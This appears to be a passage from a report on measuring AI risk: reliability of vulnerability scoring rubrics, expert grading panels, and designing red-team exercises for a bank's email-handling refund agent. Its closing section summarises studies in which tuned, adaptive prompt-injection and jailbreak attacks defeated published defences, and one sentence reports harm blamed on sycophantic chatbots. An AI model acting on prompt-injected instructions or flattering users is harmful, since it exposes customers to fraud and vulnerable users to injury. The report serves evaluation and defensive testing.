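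Some of the disagreement was reasonable. When an attacker plants code in a web page, the code runs for anyone who visits. FIRST counts the visit as an action the attack requires from another person, but 42% of the participants didn't give that answer. A single answer can change a score by a full point. The official answers for the Chrome and Acrobat flaws differ only on where the attack comes from, and the scores are 8.8 and 7.8.

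A few people worked backwards from the score they wanted. One participant was rating a missing precaution that hardly counted as a flaw, and described arbitrarily answering that the attacker needed physical access so that the score would drop to Low.

### The same people, nine months later

In the follow-up, 59 of the participants each rescored two flaws from the first survey, mixed in with two they had not seen. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one rescored flaw in a different severity band from before.

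That figure counts people, each of whom had two chances to change. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed band. Of these, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the group had not become noticeably stricter or more lenient. The researchers had chosen two of the four flaws because people agreed less about them than about similar flaws in the first survey, and the other two were missing precautions, so the rate for typical flaws is probably lower. Even so, if the bank's analyst rescored the refund flaw in September and it rose from Medium to High, the rise could easily be due to a change in the analyst's judgement alone.

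### What explained the errors

Wunder and colleagues also compared each participant's answers with the ones FIRST's examples imply, and looked for traits associated with answering correctly. Years of CVSS use, self-rated knowledge of the documentation and FIRST's training course made no detectable difference. However, only 11 participants had taken the course for version 3.1, so the study had little chance of detecting a benefit from training.

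People who used the official documents while scoring did better, and so did people who scored well on a seven-question quiz about the rules. This result is partly circular, since the right answers came from the same documents. About 30% of participants had never read the documentation, while 77% used an online calculator, which shows only brief explanations. On one quiz question, 57% thought a rating for availability should take account of whether data is available, but under FIRST's rules it covers only the service itself.

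All the traits together explained about 12% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with CVSS than with the people using it.

That is plausible, but each participant's accuracy was measured from only five answers, so luck would have hidden part of the effect of any trait. The participants also worked alone from short descriptions. At work, 55% of them always or often have their scores reviewed, which may catch some mistakes.

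Scoring was quick, with a median of five minutes per flaw. Most participants found CVSS useful, though the paper gives the share as 80% in its headline figure and three quarters in its detailed results. One participant wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

### Earlier studies and public databases

Two earlier studies that Wunder and colleagues review compared people's scores with those in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). In Holm and Afridi (2015), 384 participants each scored ten flaws with version 2 of CVSS, and 38% of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the NVD's. Allodi and colleagues (2020) gave 30 flaws to 73 students and professionals. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and security professionals, but the scores of the more accurate groups also varied widely. Accuracy rose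 with work experience in that study, unlike in Wunder's. Allodi and colleagues left out the Scope metric because even the designers of CVSS disagreed about it.

The NVD's scores are an imperfect benchmark, though. Software makers and other organisations can also publish scores for flaws they register. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) compared these scores with the NVD's for 44,180 flaws. For 73% of the organisations, the median flaw had at least one answer that differed from the NVD's. Some organisations also scored inconsistently. Microsoft, for example, gave flaws with identical descriptions scores in different bands, including Medium and Critical.

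Not all of these differences in scores are inconsistencies, because flaws with identical descriptions can still differ. When the researchers asked the NVD and other scoring organisations about the differences, some were due to human error, but the organisations had good reasons for others. The researchers also found that consistency has improved since 2025.

### Rubrics made for AI

All of that evidence concerns ordinary software flaws. There is much less evidence on rubrics for AI, but one study measured agreement between people using AIVSS. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) used version 0.5 to score threats to a Google protocol that lets AI agents make payments. One rater scored all the threats, and eight others then scored samples from a set of 25. The eight answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

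Pairs of raters chose the same severity band 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, which would just meet Caban's proposed minimum for deployment decisions. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true figure could be too low even for exploratory work. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98. Both coefficients give raters a lot of credit for choosing nearby bands. With four bands, for example, this kind of weighting gives raters one band apart 89% of the credit for full agreement.

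Raters can also agree on a band while disagreeing about the answers. Version 0.5 averages the CVSS score and the factor sum, then multiplies the result by 0.97. If the bank's analysts had reached the same factor sums under that version, they would have scored the refund flaw 4.3 and 5.0. Both are Medium, so the study's method would have counted them as agreeing. Under version 0.8 their scores are also 0.7 apart, but one is Medium and the other is High. No study appears to have tested agreement on version 0.8.

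*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents another rubric, which scores an AI project's security precautions from 0 to 3. Two assessors scored 15 precautions in each of two open-source projects. They agreed exactly on 18 of the 30 scores and were one level apart on 11 more. Cohen's kappa was 0.41 when every disagreement counted equally, and 0.73 when scores one level apart counted as mostly in agreement.

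The assessors disagreed mostly when a project's documents described a precaution but no file showed that the software enforced it. For example, one assessor scored a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2. Huang and colleagues proved mathematically that their formula behaves consistently, but it still gives different results when assessors enter different scores.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.79 for a rubric that grades safety research. That figure comes from only eight papers, and grading a paper is a different task from rating an AI system.

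### Do high scores pick out the flaws that attackers use?

Analysts could agree perfectly on scores and still fix the wrong flaws first. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, so a good test of the scores is whether the exploited flaws had higher ones than the rest.

Allodi and Massacci checked this for an older version of CVSS in *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014). Using a design borrowed from medicine, they matched flaws that attackers had exploited with similar flaws that nobody was known to have exploited, and compared the scores. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than picking flaws at random. Whether someone had published a working demonstration of the attack was a better guide.

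The CVSS base score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is. FIRST has a separate system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data on past attacks to estimate the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) sorted the scores from several systems, including CVSS and EPSS, into levels and found kappas close to zero between systems. These kappas don't show which system predicts attacks better. Kappa will also be near zero if one system rates most flaws High and another rates most of them Low, even if both rank the flaws in the same order.

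EPSS can't help with the refund flaw because it covers only flaws in the public CVE catalogue, which would not normally include a weakness in one bank's own agent. The bank would have to keep its own record of the scores it gave and the flaws thieves later used.

### When the rubric is wrong

Even careful raters can reach the wrong verdict with a poor rubric. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of AI responses with an established verdict on which was better, and had experts write yes-or-no criteria for each request. Two people then judged 100 of the pairs. They matched the established verdict 92% of the time with the experts' criteria but only 61% with criteria written by a Gemini model, when guessing would give about 50%.

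In one example, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria favoured a response that asked for the rate. The model's criteria covered the arithmetic, so they favoured a response that made up a rate of 3%. In another example, a user asked for explicit content about a real person, and the model's criteria rewarded detail without mentioning refusal. Three of the five methods for generating criteria produced more than 13 per request on average, but still missed about half of the experts' criteria.

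The researchers picked pairs in which appearances were often misleading, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary material. A choice between two responses is also easier to check than a severity score for a flaw.

### Writing and testing a rubric

The first step is to write criteria that a rater can check. The bank's analysts found that they could not check the word "critical" in the AIVSS autonomy factor. The bank could ask instead whether the agent can move money without a person's approval. The RubricBench experts limited each criterion to one yes-or-no condition and wrote it before seeing any responses, so that the responses could not influence it.

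Each criterion should also specify what evidence counts. Huang and colleagues list the files an assessor may use for each precaution, and score a precaution 0 if the evidence is missing. This makes scores easier to reproduce, though it penalises a project that is well protected but badly documented.

Each level needs worked examples, especially near the boundaries. For autonomy, the bank might give 0 if a clerk releases every refund, 0.5 if the agent can pay up to $20 alone, and 1 if it can pay the full $200 alone. These examples belong beside the question. FIRST had already published an example that settled the argument about code planted in web pages, but it was in one of three separate documents that many people never opened.

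Raters should then practise on cases with known answers and discuss their mistakes. The evidence that training helps is limited. Aviv and colleagues gave every rater the same two practice cases, so there is no way to tell from the study how much the practice helped. A short quiz on the rules is probably a better check than asking people how expert they are, because quiz results predicted accuracy in Wunder's study and self-rated knowledge did not.

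After that, two people should independently score the same sample, including cases near the boundaries. If the bank used 30 flaws, CVSS scoring alone would take each analyst two and a half hours at five minutes per flaw, and the agent factors would add to that. Spreading the work out would be wise, since several experts in Wunder's pilot felt drained after scoring ten flaws in a row.

The bank should calculate agreement for each criterion as well as for the total. If one analyst gives a point for autonomy and none for memory, and another does the reverse, their totals match even though they disagree on both criteria. The bank could also have the same analysts rescore some of the flaws a few months later to see how much each analyst's judgement drifts.

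Finally, the raters should work out why they disagreed on particular criteria. If they relied on different evidence, the rubric should say which evidence to use. If they read a word differently, the word needs a clearer definition or another example. If they disagree about what matters, someone with authority has to decide and write the decision down. Huang's assessors looked at the evidence again together, and if it was still unclear, they kept the lower score. Raters should report their level of agreement from before any such discussion, because they will nearly always agree afterwards.

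The revised rubric then needs testing on new flaws, preferably with raters who didn't help to revise it, since the people who argued over the wording will remember what they meant by it. If raters keep disagreeing on a criterion, it may be better to replace it. In version 4.0 of CVSS, FIRST replaced Scope with separate questions about harm to other systems.

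## Grading by a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies on a panel's judgement instead of a scoring formula. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the fourth edition in July. Seven reviewers graded nine AI companies using evidence on 37 indicators, which the institute grouped into six domains.

The bank could run a smaller panel to grade its support agent. The organiser would choose the experts, give them all the same evidence, collect their grades separately, let them discuss their differences, combine the grades, and publish the spread.

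### Choosing the experts

Grading the bank's agent takes several kinds of knowledge. A specialist in prompt injection may know little about payment fraud, and an expert in either may not know what a bank legally owes a customer after wrongly refusing a refund. The organiser should find at least two people for each area so that they can check each other's judgement. The Future of Life Institute's panel combined machine-learning professors, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, with governance specialists and the founder of Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.

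Financial conflicts of interest are fairly easy to check. The organiser asks each candidate about jobs, shares, consulting fees and research grants connected with what the panel will grade, and publishes the answers. At the bank, this would exclude the engineer who built the agent and the company that sold the model. Other ties are less obvious. SaferAI, a non-profit that scores AI companies' safety policies, helped the company G42 write its policy and then ranked it third out of twelve. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) disclose this in the footnotes of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The disclosure lets readers discount the score, but having an outsider score G42 would have been better.

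Strong prior opinions are harder to deal with. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. People who study a danger professionally often worry about it, so these concerns don't discredit the reviewers, but they do limit what averaging the grades can achieve. Averaging partly cancels errors in different directions, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the reviewers share. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that publish their models for customers to adapt. A panel with more enthusiasts for open models might have graded Mistral differently. The institute could test this by adding a few such reviewers and comparing their grades with the rest.

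### Giving everyone the same evidence

Reviewers' grades are hard to compare if they are based on different evidence. The Future of Life Institute collected company documents, research papers, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026. It also sent a 35-question survey to each of the nine companies, and five answered. Staff arranged the material into grading sheets with a column for each company. They added a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies often follow government standards in areas where American companies make voluntary pledges.

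Whoever prepares the file greatly influences the grades. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could be very open and still disagree with that call. Reviewers were free to ignore this second indicator, but readers can't tell whether they did.

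The sheets also define each grade. In the risk assessment domain, an A requires state-of-the-art testing, independent review and no potential for serious harm, while a D means fragmented testing, no external review and poorly controlled harms. The institute wanted to grade companies against a fixed standard, so that all of them could fail if none met it. But each grade combines several criteria, and a company with state-of-the-art testing and no external review would fit part of the A description and part of the D description. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about that company and still give it different grades.

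### Three ways to combine the grades

Experts should commit to a grade before they hear anyone else's. Otherwise the first or most senior person to speak can sway the rest, making the grades less independent.

Suppose five experts separately grade the bank's agent, and their grades are B, B, B-, C+ and D-. These are worth 3.0, 3.0, 2.7, 2.3 and 0.7 on the American grade-point scale. The D- came from a payments specialist, the only one of the five who noticed, deep in the folder, that anyone can open an account at this bank in a minute.

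Plain averaging gives 2.34, which is a C+. It is quick and easy to explain, but it treats the specialist's discovery as one low grade among five. The median is B-, and would still be B- if the specialist had given a C.

The Delphi method lets the other experts learn of the discovery. The organiser sends everyone the grades and the reasons for them, without names, and each expert grades again in private. The rounds continue until the grades stop changing or the rounds reach a preset limit. Because the exchange is anonymous, nobody has to back down in front of a colleague. The four who had missed the point about new accounts might now give C+, C, C and C-, while the specialist, having learned from the others about a daily limit on refunds, might move up to a D. The average would then fall to 1.80, a C-.

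Delphi grades can also converge merely because people move their grades towards the middle of the group's once they know where it is. The organiser should ask anyone who changes a grade to explain why, and should use the first-round grades to measure agreement.

Another option is to give more weight to experts with a better record. The organiser first asks them questions with known answers. The bank could have them estimate how many of 400 test emails succeeded against each of ten older versions of the agent, and give a range they are 90% sure of. In the best-known form of this method, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts earn weight if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they claim and are narrow enough to be useful. If the payments specialist earned a weight of 0.40 and the others 0.15 each, the combined first-round grade would be

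$$0.40 \times 0.7 + 0.15 \times (3.0 + 3.0 + 2.7 + 2.3) = 1.93$$

which is also a C-.

This works only if the test questions resemble the real one. The bank can write such questions because it has old versions of its agent and can count refunds, but nobody has a set of past AI catastrophes for testing the people who grade AI companies. A reviewer who is good at predicting test scores may be no better than others at judging whether a company would keep a promise to pause. Ten questions are also few enough that a lucky expert could outscore a good one. Averaging and Delphi are probably the realistic choices for grading whole companies.

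With any of these methods, the organiser should publish the spread of grades as well as the result, for example "C+, with grades from D- to B". A manager who sees only the "C+" has no reason to ask who gave the D- and why.

### The grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and could weigh the indicators within a domain however they liked. The institute took a plain average of the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. It kept the individual grades confidential.

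The last column of the table shows the letter each company would have received if the institute had rounded to the nearest grade.

| Company | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
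| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The published letter grades appear to be rounded down, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04. Rounding to the nearest grade would change six of the nine letters and leave only Mistral with an F. The institute also gives OpenAI a C in its score tables but a C+ in one passage of text. The numerical scores are therefore a better guide than the letters.

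Small gaps between scores mean little. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If five reviewers graded each domain, one of them could produce a gap of that size by changing a single D to a D+. But no plausible change to a few grades would reverse the gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral.

Companies did worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got higher than a D+, and six of the nine got an F. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening pledges to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. The best grade in any domain was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing.

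Reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, but every domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. The ten indicators for information sharing therefore count as much in total as the four for existential safety. For someone concerned mainly about losing control of advanced AI, the existential safety grade is more useful than the overall score. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a D+ in that domain.

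The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several limits to its grading. Its evidence is mostly public, so it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It has to assume official company reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It also says that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent.

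### Why outsiders can't measure the panel's agreement

Readers can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed, because an intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha requires each reviewer's grade for each company, and the institute publishes only averages. A domain score of 2.0 could come from five reviewers who all gave a C, or from a panel that gave two As, a C and two Fs.

The institute's summaries contain signs of disagreement among reviewers. Some found little to evaluate in the lower-ranked companies' governance, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported there. Outsiders can't tell how much this disagreement affected the grades.

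Confidentiality probably helps reviewers to be candid about companies that may one day fund their research or hire their students. The institute could still publish each reviewer's grades, with numbers in place of names. If readers could identify the reviewers anyway on such a small panel, it could publish only the standard deviation of the grades behind each average. Nine companies are too few for a precise estimate of reliability, but even a rough one would show whether the reviewers broadly agreed.

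### Fixed criteria for the same companies

SaferAI rates some of the same companies with much less room for discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, which are published policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria with fixed weights and gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each one. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the practice, and 100% means it is exemplary.

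SaferAI's weights are nested, and a reader can use them to calculate how much each criterion counts toward the total, which isn't possible for a grade in the AI Safety Index. In SaferAI scores that the Future of Life Institute (2025) included in the evidence for an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks described in the research literature and 10% for justifying the risks it left out. Each counted for half of a group of criteria, so the group score was 30%. That group made up 40% of the score for identifying risks, which made up a quarter of the total. Covering the literature therefore counted for 5% of the total, and raising that score from 50% to 75% would have gained Anthropic 1.25 points.

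In the study by Stelling and colleagues, the twelve companies' total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%. The researchers took their standard, which they describe as aspirational, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades.

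The Future of Life Institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for its own safety frameworks domain but had its own reviewers do the grading. Five companies have published frameworks and appear in both ratings:

| Company | SaferAI score | AI Safety Index grade for frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

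The two rankings are almost the same, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places. The scores differ much more, since 34% would be a fail in most schools and a B- is a respectable pass. It is therefore safer to conclude that Anthropic has one of the stronger frameworks than that its framework is good or bad. The comparison is inexact because the two groups read different versions of some frameworks. SaferAI scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, and the panel read a later version that several reviewers disliked.

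Fixed criteria also have problems. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework commits a company to a process but don't assess the quality of that process, so a company can score well for setting a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. A company can also break its commitments. xAI released its Grok 4 model without publishing the accompanying safety document, although its framework had committed it to sharing the kind of results such a document contains.

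SaferAI hasn't measured agreement between independent scorers either. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two colleagues reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. But the team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so readers can rescore a sample and see how often their scores match SaferAI's. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), an earlier proposal, asks graders to give each criterion a letter grade. It acknowledges that graders might struggle to distinguish the six grades, and that it weights the criteria equally although they probably aren't equally important.

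### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot responses

A recent study of chatbot safety shows how far experts can disagree even with a detailed rubric. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 responses to invented messages from people with mental health problems. Four language models wrote 90 responses each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. After a 90-minute session in which they practised together and discussed their differences, the psychiatrists scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

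The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, depending on the factor, and the researchers count anything below 0.40 as poor. It was 0.186 for the severity of potential harm, so less than a fifth of the variation in those scores came from real differences between the responses.

Jafari and colleagues report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their shared mean by an average of 0.598 points on responses that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 on responses about attention deficit disorder. However, the figure was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. These gaps are small on a five-point scale, and comparing topics from near the top and bottom of a list of ten tends to exaggerate the difference. It is safer to conclude only that the psychiatrists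 agreed no better on topics where a mistake could be fatal than on others.

Reliability may be low partly because the responses are alike. If four modern chatbots all give decent answers, raters have little real variation to detect, and minor differences of opinion dominate the statistics. But this can't explain the worst result, which was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly a response acknowledges the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor. Another gave a 4 to 170 responses, 163 of which the first had given a 2.

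Interviews showed why the three psychiatrists' scores differed, and all three positions seem reasonable. The strictest gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not pretend to offer therapy. The third cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and never ask again.

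The study had only three raters, all trained in the United States, and each rated every response once, so it can't show how consistent each rater was over time. The paper also describes a 5 on its harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another. This doesn't affect the agreement figures, but it leaves unclear whether the psychiatrist who was strict about boundaries was also strict about harm.

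### How many experts would be enough?

Averaging more raters makes a score more stable, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. Let $r$ be the reliability of one rater, so that a share $r$ of the variation is real and the remaining $1 - r$ is unwanted. Averaging $k$ independent raters leaves the real part alone and divides the unwanted part by $k$. The reliability of the average is then

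$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1 - r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

For three raters, this gives 0.22 on boundaries and 0.56 on active listening, the factor with the best agreement. Both match the figures that Jafari and colleagues calculated for the average of their three psychiatrists. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed for a chosen target:

$$k = \frac{r_k}{1 - r_k} \times \frac{1 - r}{r}$$

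The researchers call a reliability of 0.75 or more excellent. With that target, the first fraction is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3. Reaching the target for boundaries would take 3 × 0.913 / 0.087 = 31.5 psychiatrists, rounded up to 32. For active listening, it would take 3 × 0.705 / 0.295 = 7.2, rounded up to 8.

| Factor | One rater | Average of three | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |
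| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 12 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 12 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 9 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 8 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |

These are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval for boundaries runs from 0.051 to 0.123, which corresponds to 56 raters at the low end and 22 at the high end. The formula also assumes that the extra psychiatrists would resemble the first three and judge independently.

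Across all eight factors together, the reliability of one psychiatrist was 0.269. If the AI Safety Index's seven reviewers agreed no better than that, the same calculation gives their average grade a reliability of 0.72, or 0.60 in a domain that only four of them graded. Their real agreement is probably higher, because Anthropic and Mistral differ far more than two chatbot responses do, but only the institute has the data to check this.

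### When the average is stable but nobody believes it

Suppose a hospital hires 32 psychiatrists to grade its chatbot on boundaries. Half give it a 2 because they insist on an explicit reminder that the chatbot is an AI, and half give it a 4 because they think a referral to a professional is enough, so the average is 3. If the hospital hires another 32 from the same population, the average will again be very close to 3. The score is therefore reliable, even though none of the 64 psychiatrists thinks the chatbot deserves a 3.

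The average also depends on whom the hospital invites. With 24 lenient psychiatrists and 8 strict ones, the same chatbot would average 3.5. Adding raters reduces the effect of chance on a score, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot ought to give the reminder. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging in such cases amounts to a policy choice that nobody made deliberately.

They doubt that more training or discussion would help, because experts might have to abandon a defensible view in order to agree. They seem right about the underlying dispute, but a separate yes-or-no item on whether a response contains the words "I am an AI" would at least narrow the argument to how many points a response should lose for omitting that reminder.

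Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts state their general approach before they start grading, so that readers can compare the grades from each school of thought. They also suggest putting a human in charge of any case on which the experts strongly disagree. The bank could do both. If some of its experts would refuse every doubtful refund, and others think turning away an honest customer is worse than losing $50, its managers should get a grade from each group and choose between the two policies.

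### Things no checklist foresaw

Supporters of panels can argue that experts notice problems a checklist doesn't cover, and the AI Safety Index contains some good examples. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, and someone using a checklist of what a good policy contains would have passed it. The Index's reviewers marked the company down because it was enforcing an agreement that stopped a person from criticising it.

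Another reviewer objected to treating alignment, the effort to make models do what people want, as a company's main safety strategy. The reviewer said that some of the worst harms so far, including psychosis and suicide among users, arguably came from chatbots that were too eager to please. A rubric that awarded points for alignment research would not have measured this risk.

The case for expert judgement is strong where the risks are new or where companies have learned what the checklist rewards. It is weaker when experts don't give their reasons, because readers can't tell insight from prejudice. The Future of Life Institute let its reviewers add brief justifications but didn't require them. Requiring a sentence or two for each grade would be an easy improvement. Rubrics can also be updated to cover what experts notice, and this year the institute added major safety incidents as a separate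 indicator.

### Votes and incidents in OWASP's Top 10

Experts' opinions about which risks matter can also be compared with real incidents. OWASP, the group behind AIVSS, publishes a ranked list of the ten most critical security risks for applications built on language models. Expert consensus determined the ranking in earlier editions. The August 2026 edition drew on the views of hundreds of specialists and on research into thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in OWASP's announcement that the project had tested the community's expertise against those incidents.

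According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, a vote by practitioners counted for 75% of the ranking and incident data for 25%. The data came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

With those weights, a high score from the vote can outweigh a large difference in recorded incidents. Suppose each risk gets up to 10 points from the vote and up to 10 from the incidents. A risk with 10 from the vote and 0 from the incidents scores 7.5, while one with 6 from the vote and 10 from the incidents scores 7.0. Equal weights would reverse the order, with scores of 5 and 8.

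Something similar happened with prompt injection, the weakness in the bank's agent. Practitioners voted it first and it stayed first, but according to CyberSaint it would have dropped out of the top ten on incident data alone. OWASP attributes this to years of defensive work that have prevented many attacks from succeeding. That is plausible, but the incident record would look the same if practitioners overestimated the danger, or if victims rarely noticed or reported these attacks. Testers could help distinguish between these explanations by attacking the same applications with their defences on and off.

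By contrast, misinformation is among the top risks by number of incidents but ranked only seventh, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A chatbot's false statement is often public and easy to recognise, so it may be more likely to enter a database than a covert theft of data.

The opinions matched the data most clearly on "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in OWASP's announcement, takes this match as a sign that companies should start there. For the bank, that would mean looking at what the agent can do with a refund before trying to make it resist every hostile email.

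## Running a red-team exercise

A red team gets direct evidence about an attack by trying it. Before its testers send the first hostile email, the bank has to decide whether it wants to find unknown failures or estimate how often attacks succeed, because an exercise designed for one aim usually serves the other badly.

### Finding failures or estimating a rate

Testers who are looking for unknown failures should follow their hunches. If the 40th test email gets an odd reply, the next 50 should probably explore why. Those 50 emails will bias any estimate of a success rate, because they all target something the tester already thought was weak.

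To estimate a rate, the bank has to fix the tasks and the definition of success beforehand, and its testers have to keep to the plan. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes an exercise of this kind, in which 127 remote workers attacked three systems: the model GPT-5 Mini, a version trained to follow the right instructions when instructions conflict, and the trained version with a filter on its output. Each worker attacked ten assigned pairings of a system with a type of task, and most pairings went to 17 workers. The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained version and 7.1% against the trained version with the filter. They made more attempts per task against the two stronger systems, so giving up early doesn't explain the lower rates.

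| Choice | To find unknown failures | To estimate a rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | As varied as the budget allows | The same mix for every system |
| Tasks | Testers choose | The organiser assigns |
| Payment | For each new kind of failure | The same terms for every task |
| Stopping | When new kinds of failure become rare | At a limit fixed in advance |
| Result | A list of failures | A rate and its uncertainty |

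The bank could run a free search first and then turn what it finds into a fixed test for later versions of the agent.

### Threat model, access and instructions

CSET calls the threat model the core design feature of an exercise, because it determines which tests are fair and which results count as harmful. The bank's threat model might describe a stranger who wants money or other customers' details, can only send email, and can send a few hundred messages before the fraud team notices. The bank would need a separate threat model and test for a dishonest employee who can edit the agent's instructions.

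Software for testing AI systems has a built-in threat model, which buyers may not notice. CSET surveyed 23 tools and found that they range from ready-made tests with a fixed list of prompts to frameworks in which testers supply their own data and code. A fixed list is convenient, but it may miss attacks in which the attacker reads the agent's reply and changes approach.

The next choice is how much the attackers can see. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access: the model's complete inner workings, its outputs and the probabilities behind them, or only its outputs. The bank's thieves can see only the outputs. But they could rent a similar model, practise on it in private and send the bank only the emails that worked, so the bank should let its testers practise on a similar model too.

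The written instructions to testers matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found 13 ways in which the instructions and their context vary, including the testers' expertise, time limits and rewards. In an experiment, the researchers then rewrote five real sets of instructions for three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same attacking model. The model produced 100 attacks from each version, which the researchers tried on five target models.

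Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). It was also sometimes lower when they named a more specific harm. On the most heavily guarded target, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named physical harm in general and about 5% when they named something narrower.

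The results for examples and definitions are weak evidence, because both were fixed features of the five original texts and other differences between those texts could explain the results. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, so those results are firmer. They estimate that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Both figures are rough because the study covered only three kinds of harm and five targets. It is also unclear how similarly human testers would react. Still, the instructions are part of the method, so a report that gives a success rate without them is incomplete.

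Feffer and colleagues also point out that an exercise can't rule out harms that nobody asked the testers to look for. If the bank's instructions cover only refunds, a clean result is little evidence that the system doesn't leak account details.

### Specialists, the public or software

Red-teamers have to be able to adapt their attacks to the defence they are testing. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, tuning their methods to each one. The original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two of the defences had let through as few as 1% of a standard list of attacks, but an automated search that adjusted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. People in an online competition also found 265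 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other.

Evidence is mixed on whether people or software are better at attacking AI systems. Nasr and colleagues considered human testers the most effective source of tailored attacks. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks had higher success rates on most of its challenges, especially those suited to systematic search, while people sometimes did better on those that needed creativity. If the more skilled participants were the ones who automated their attacks, this comparison overstates the advantage of automation.

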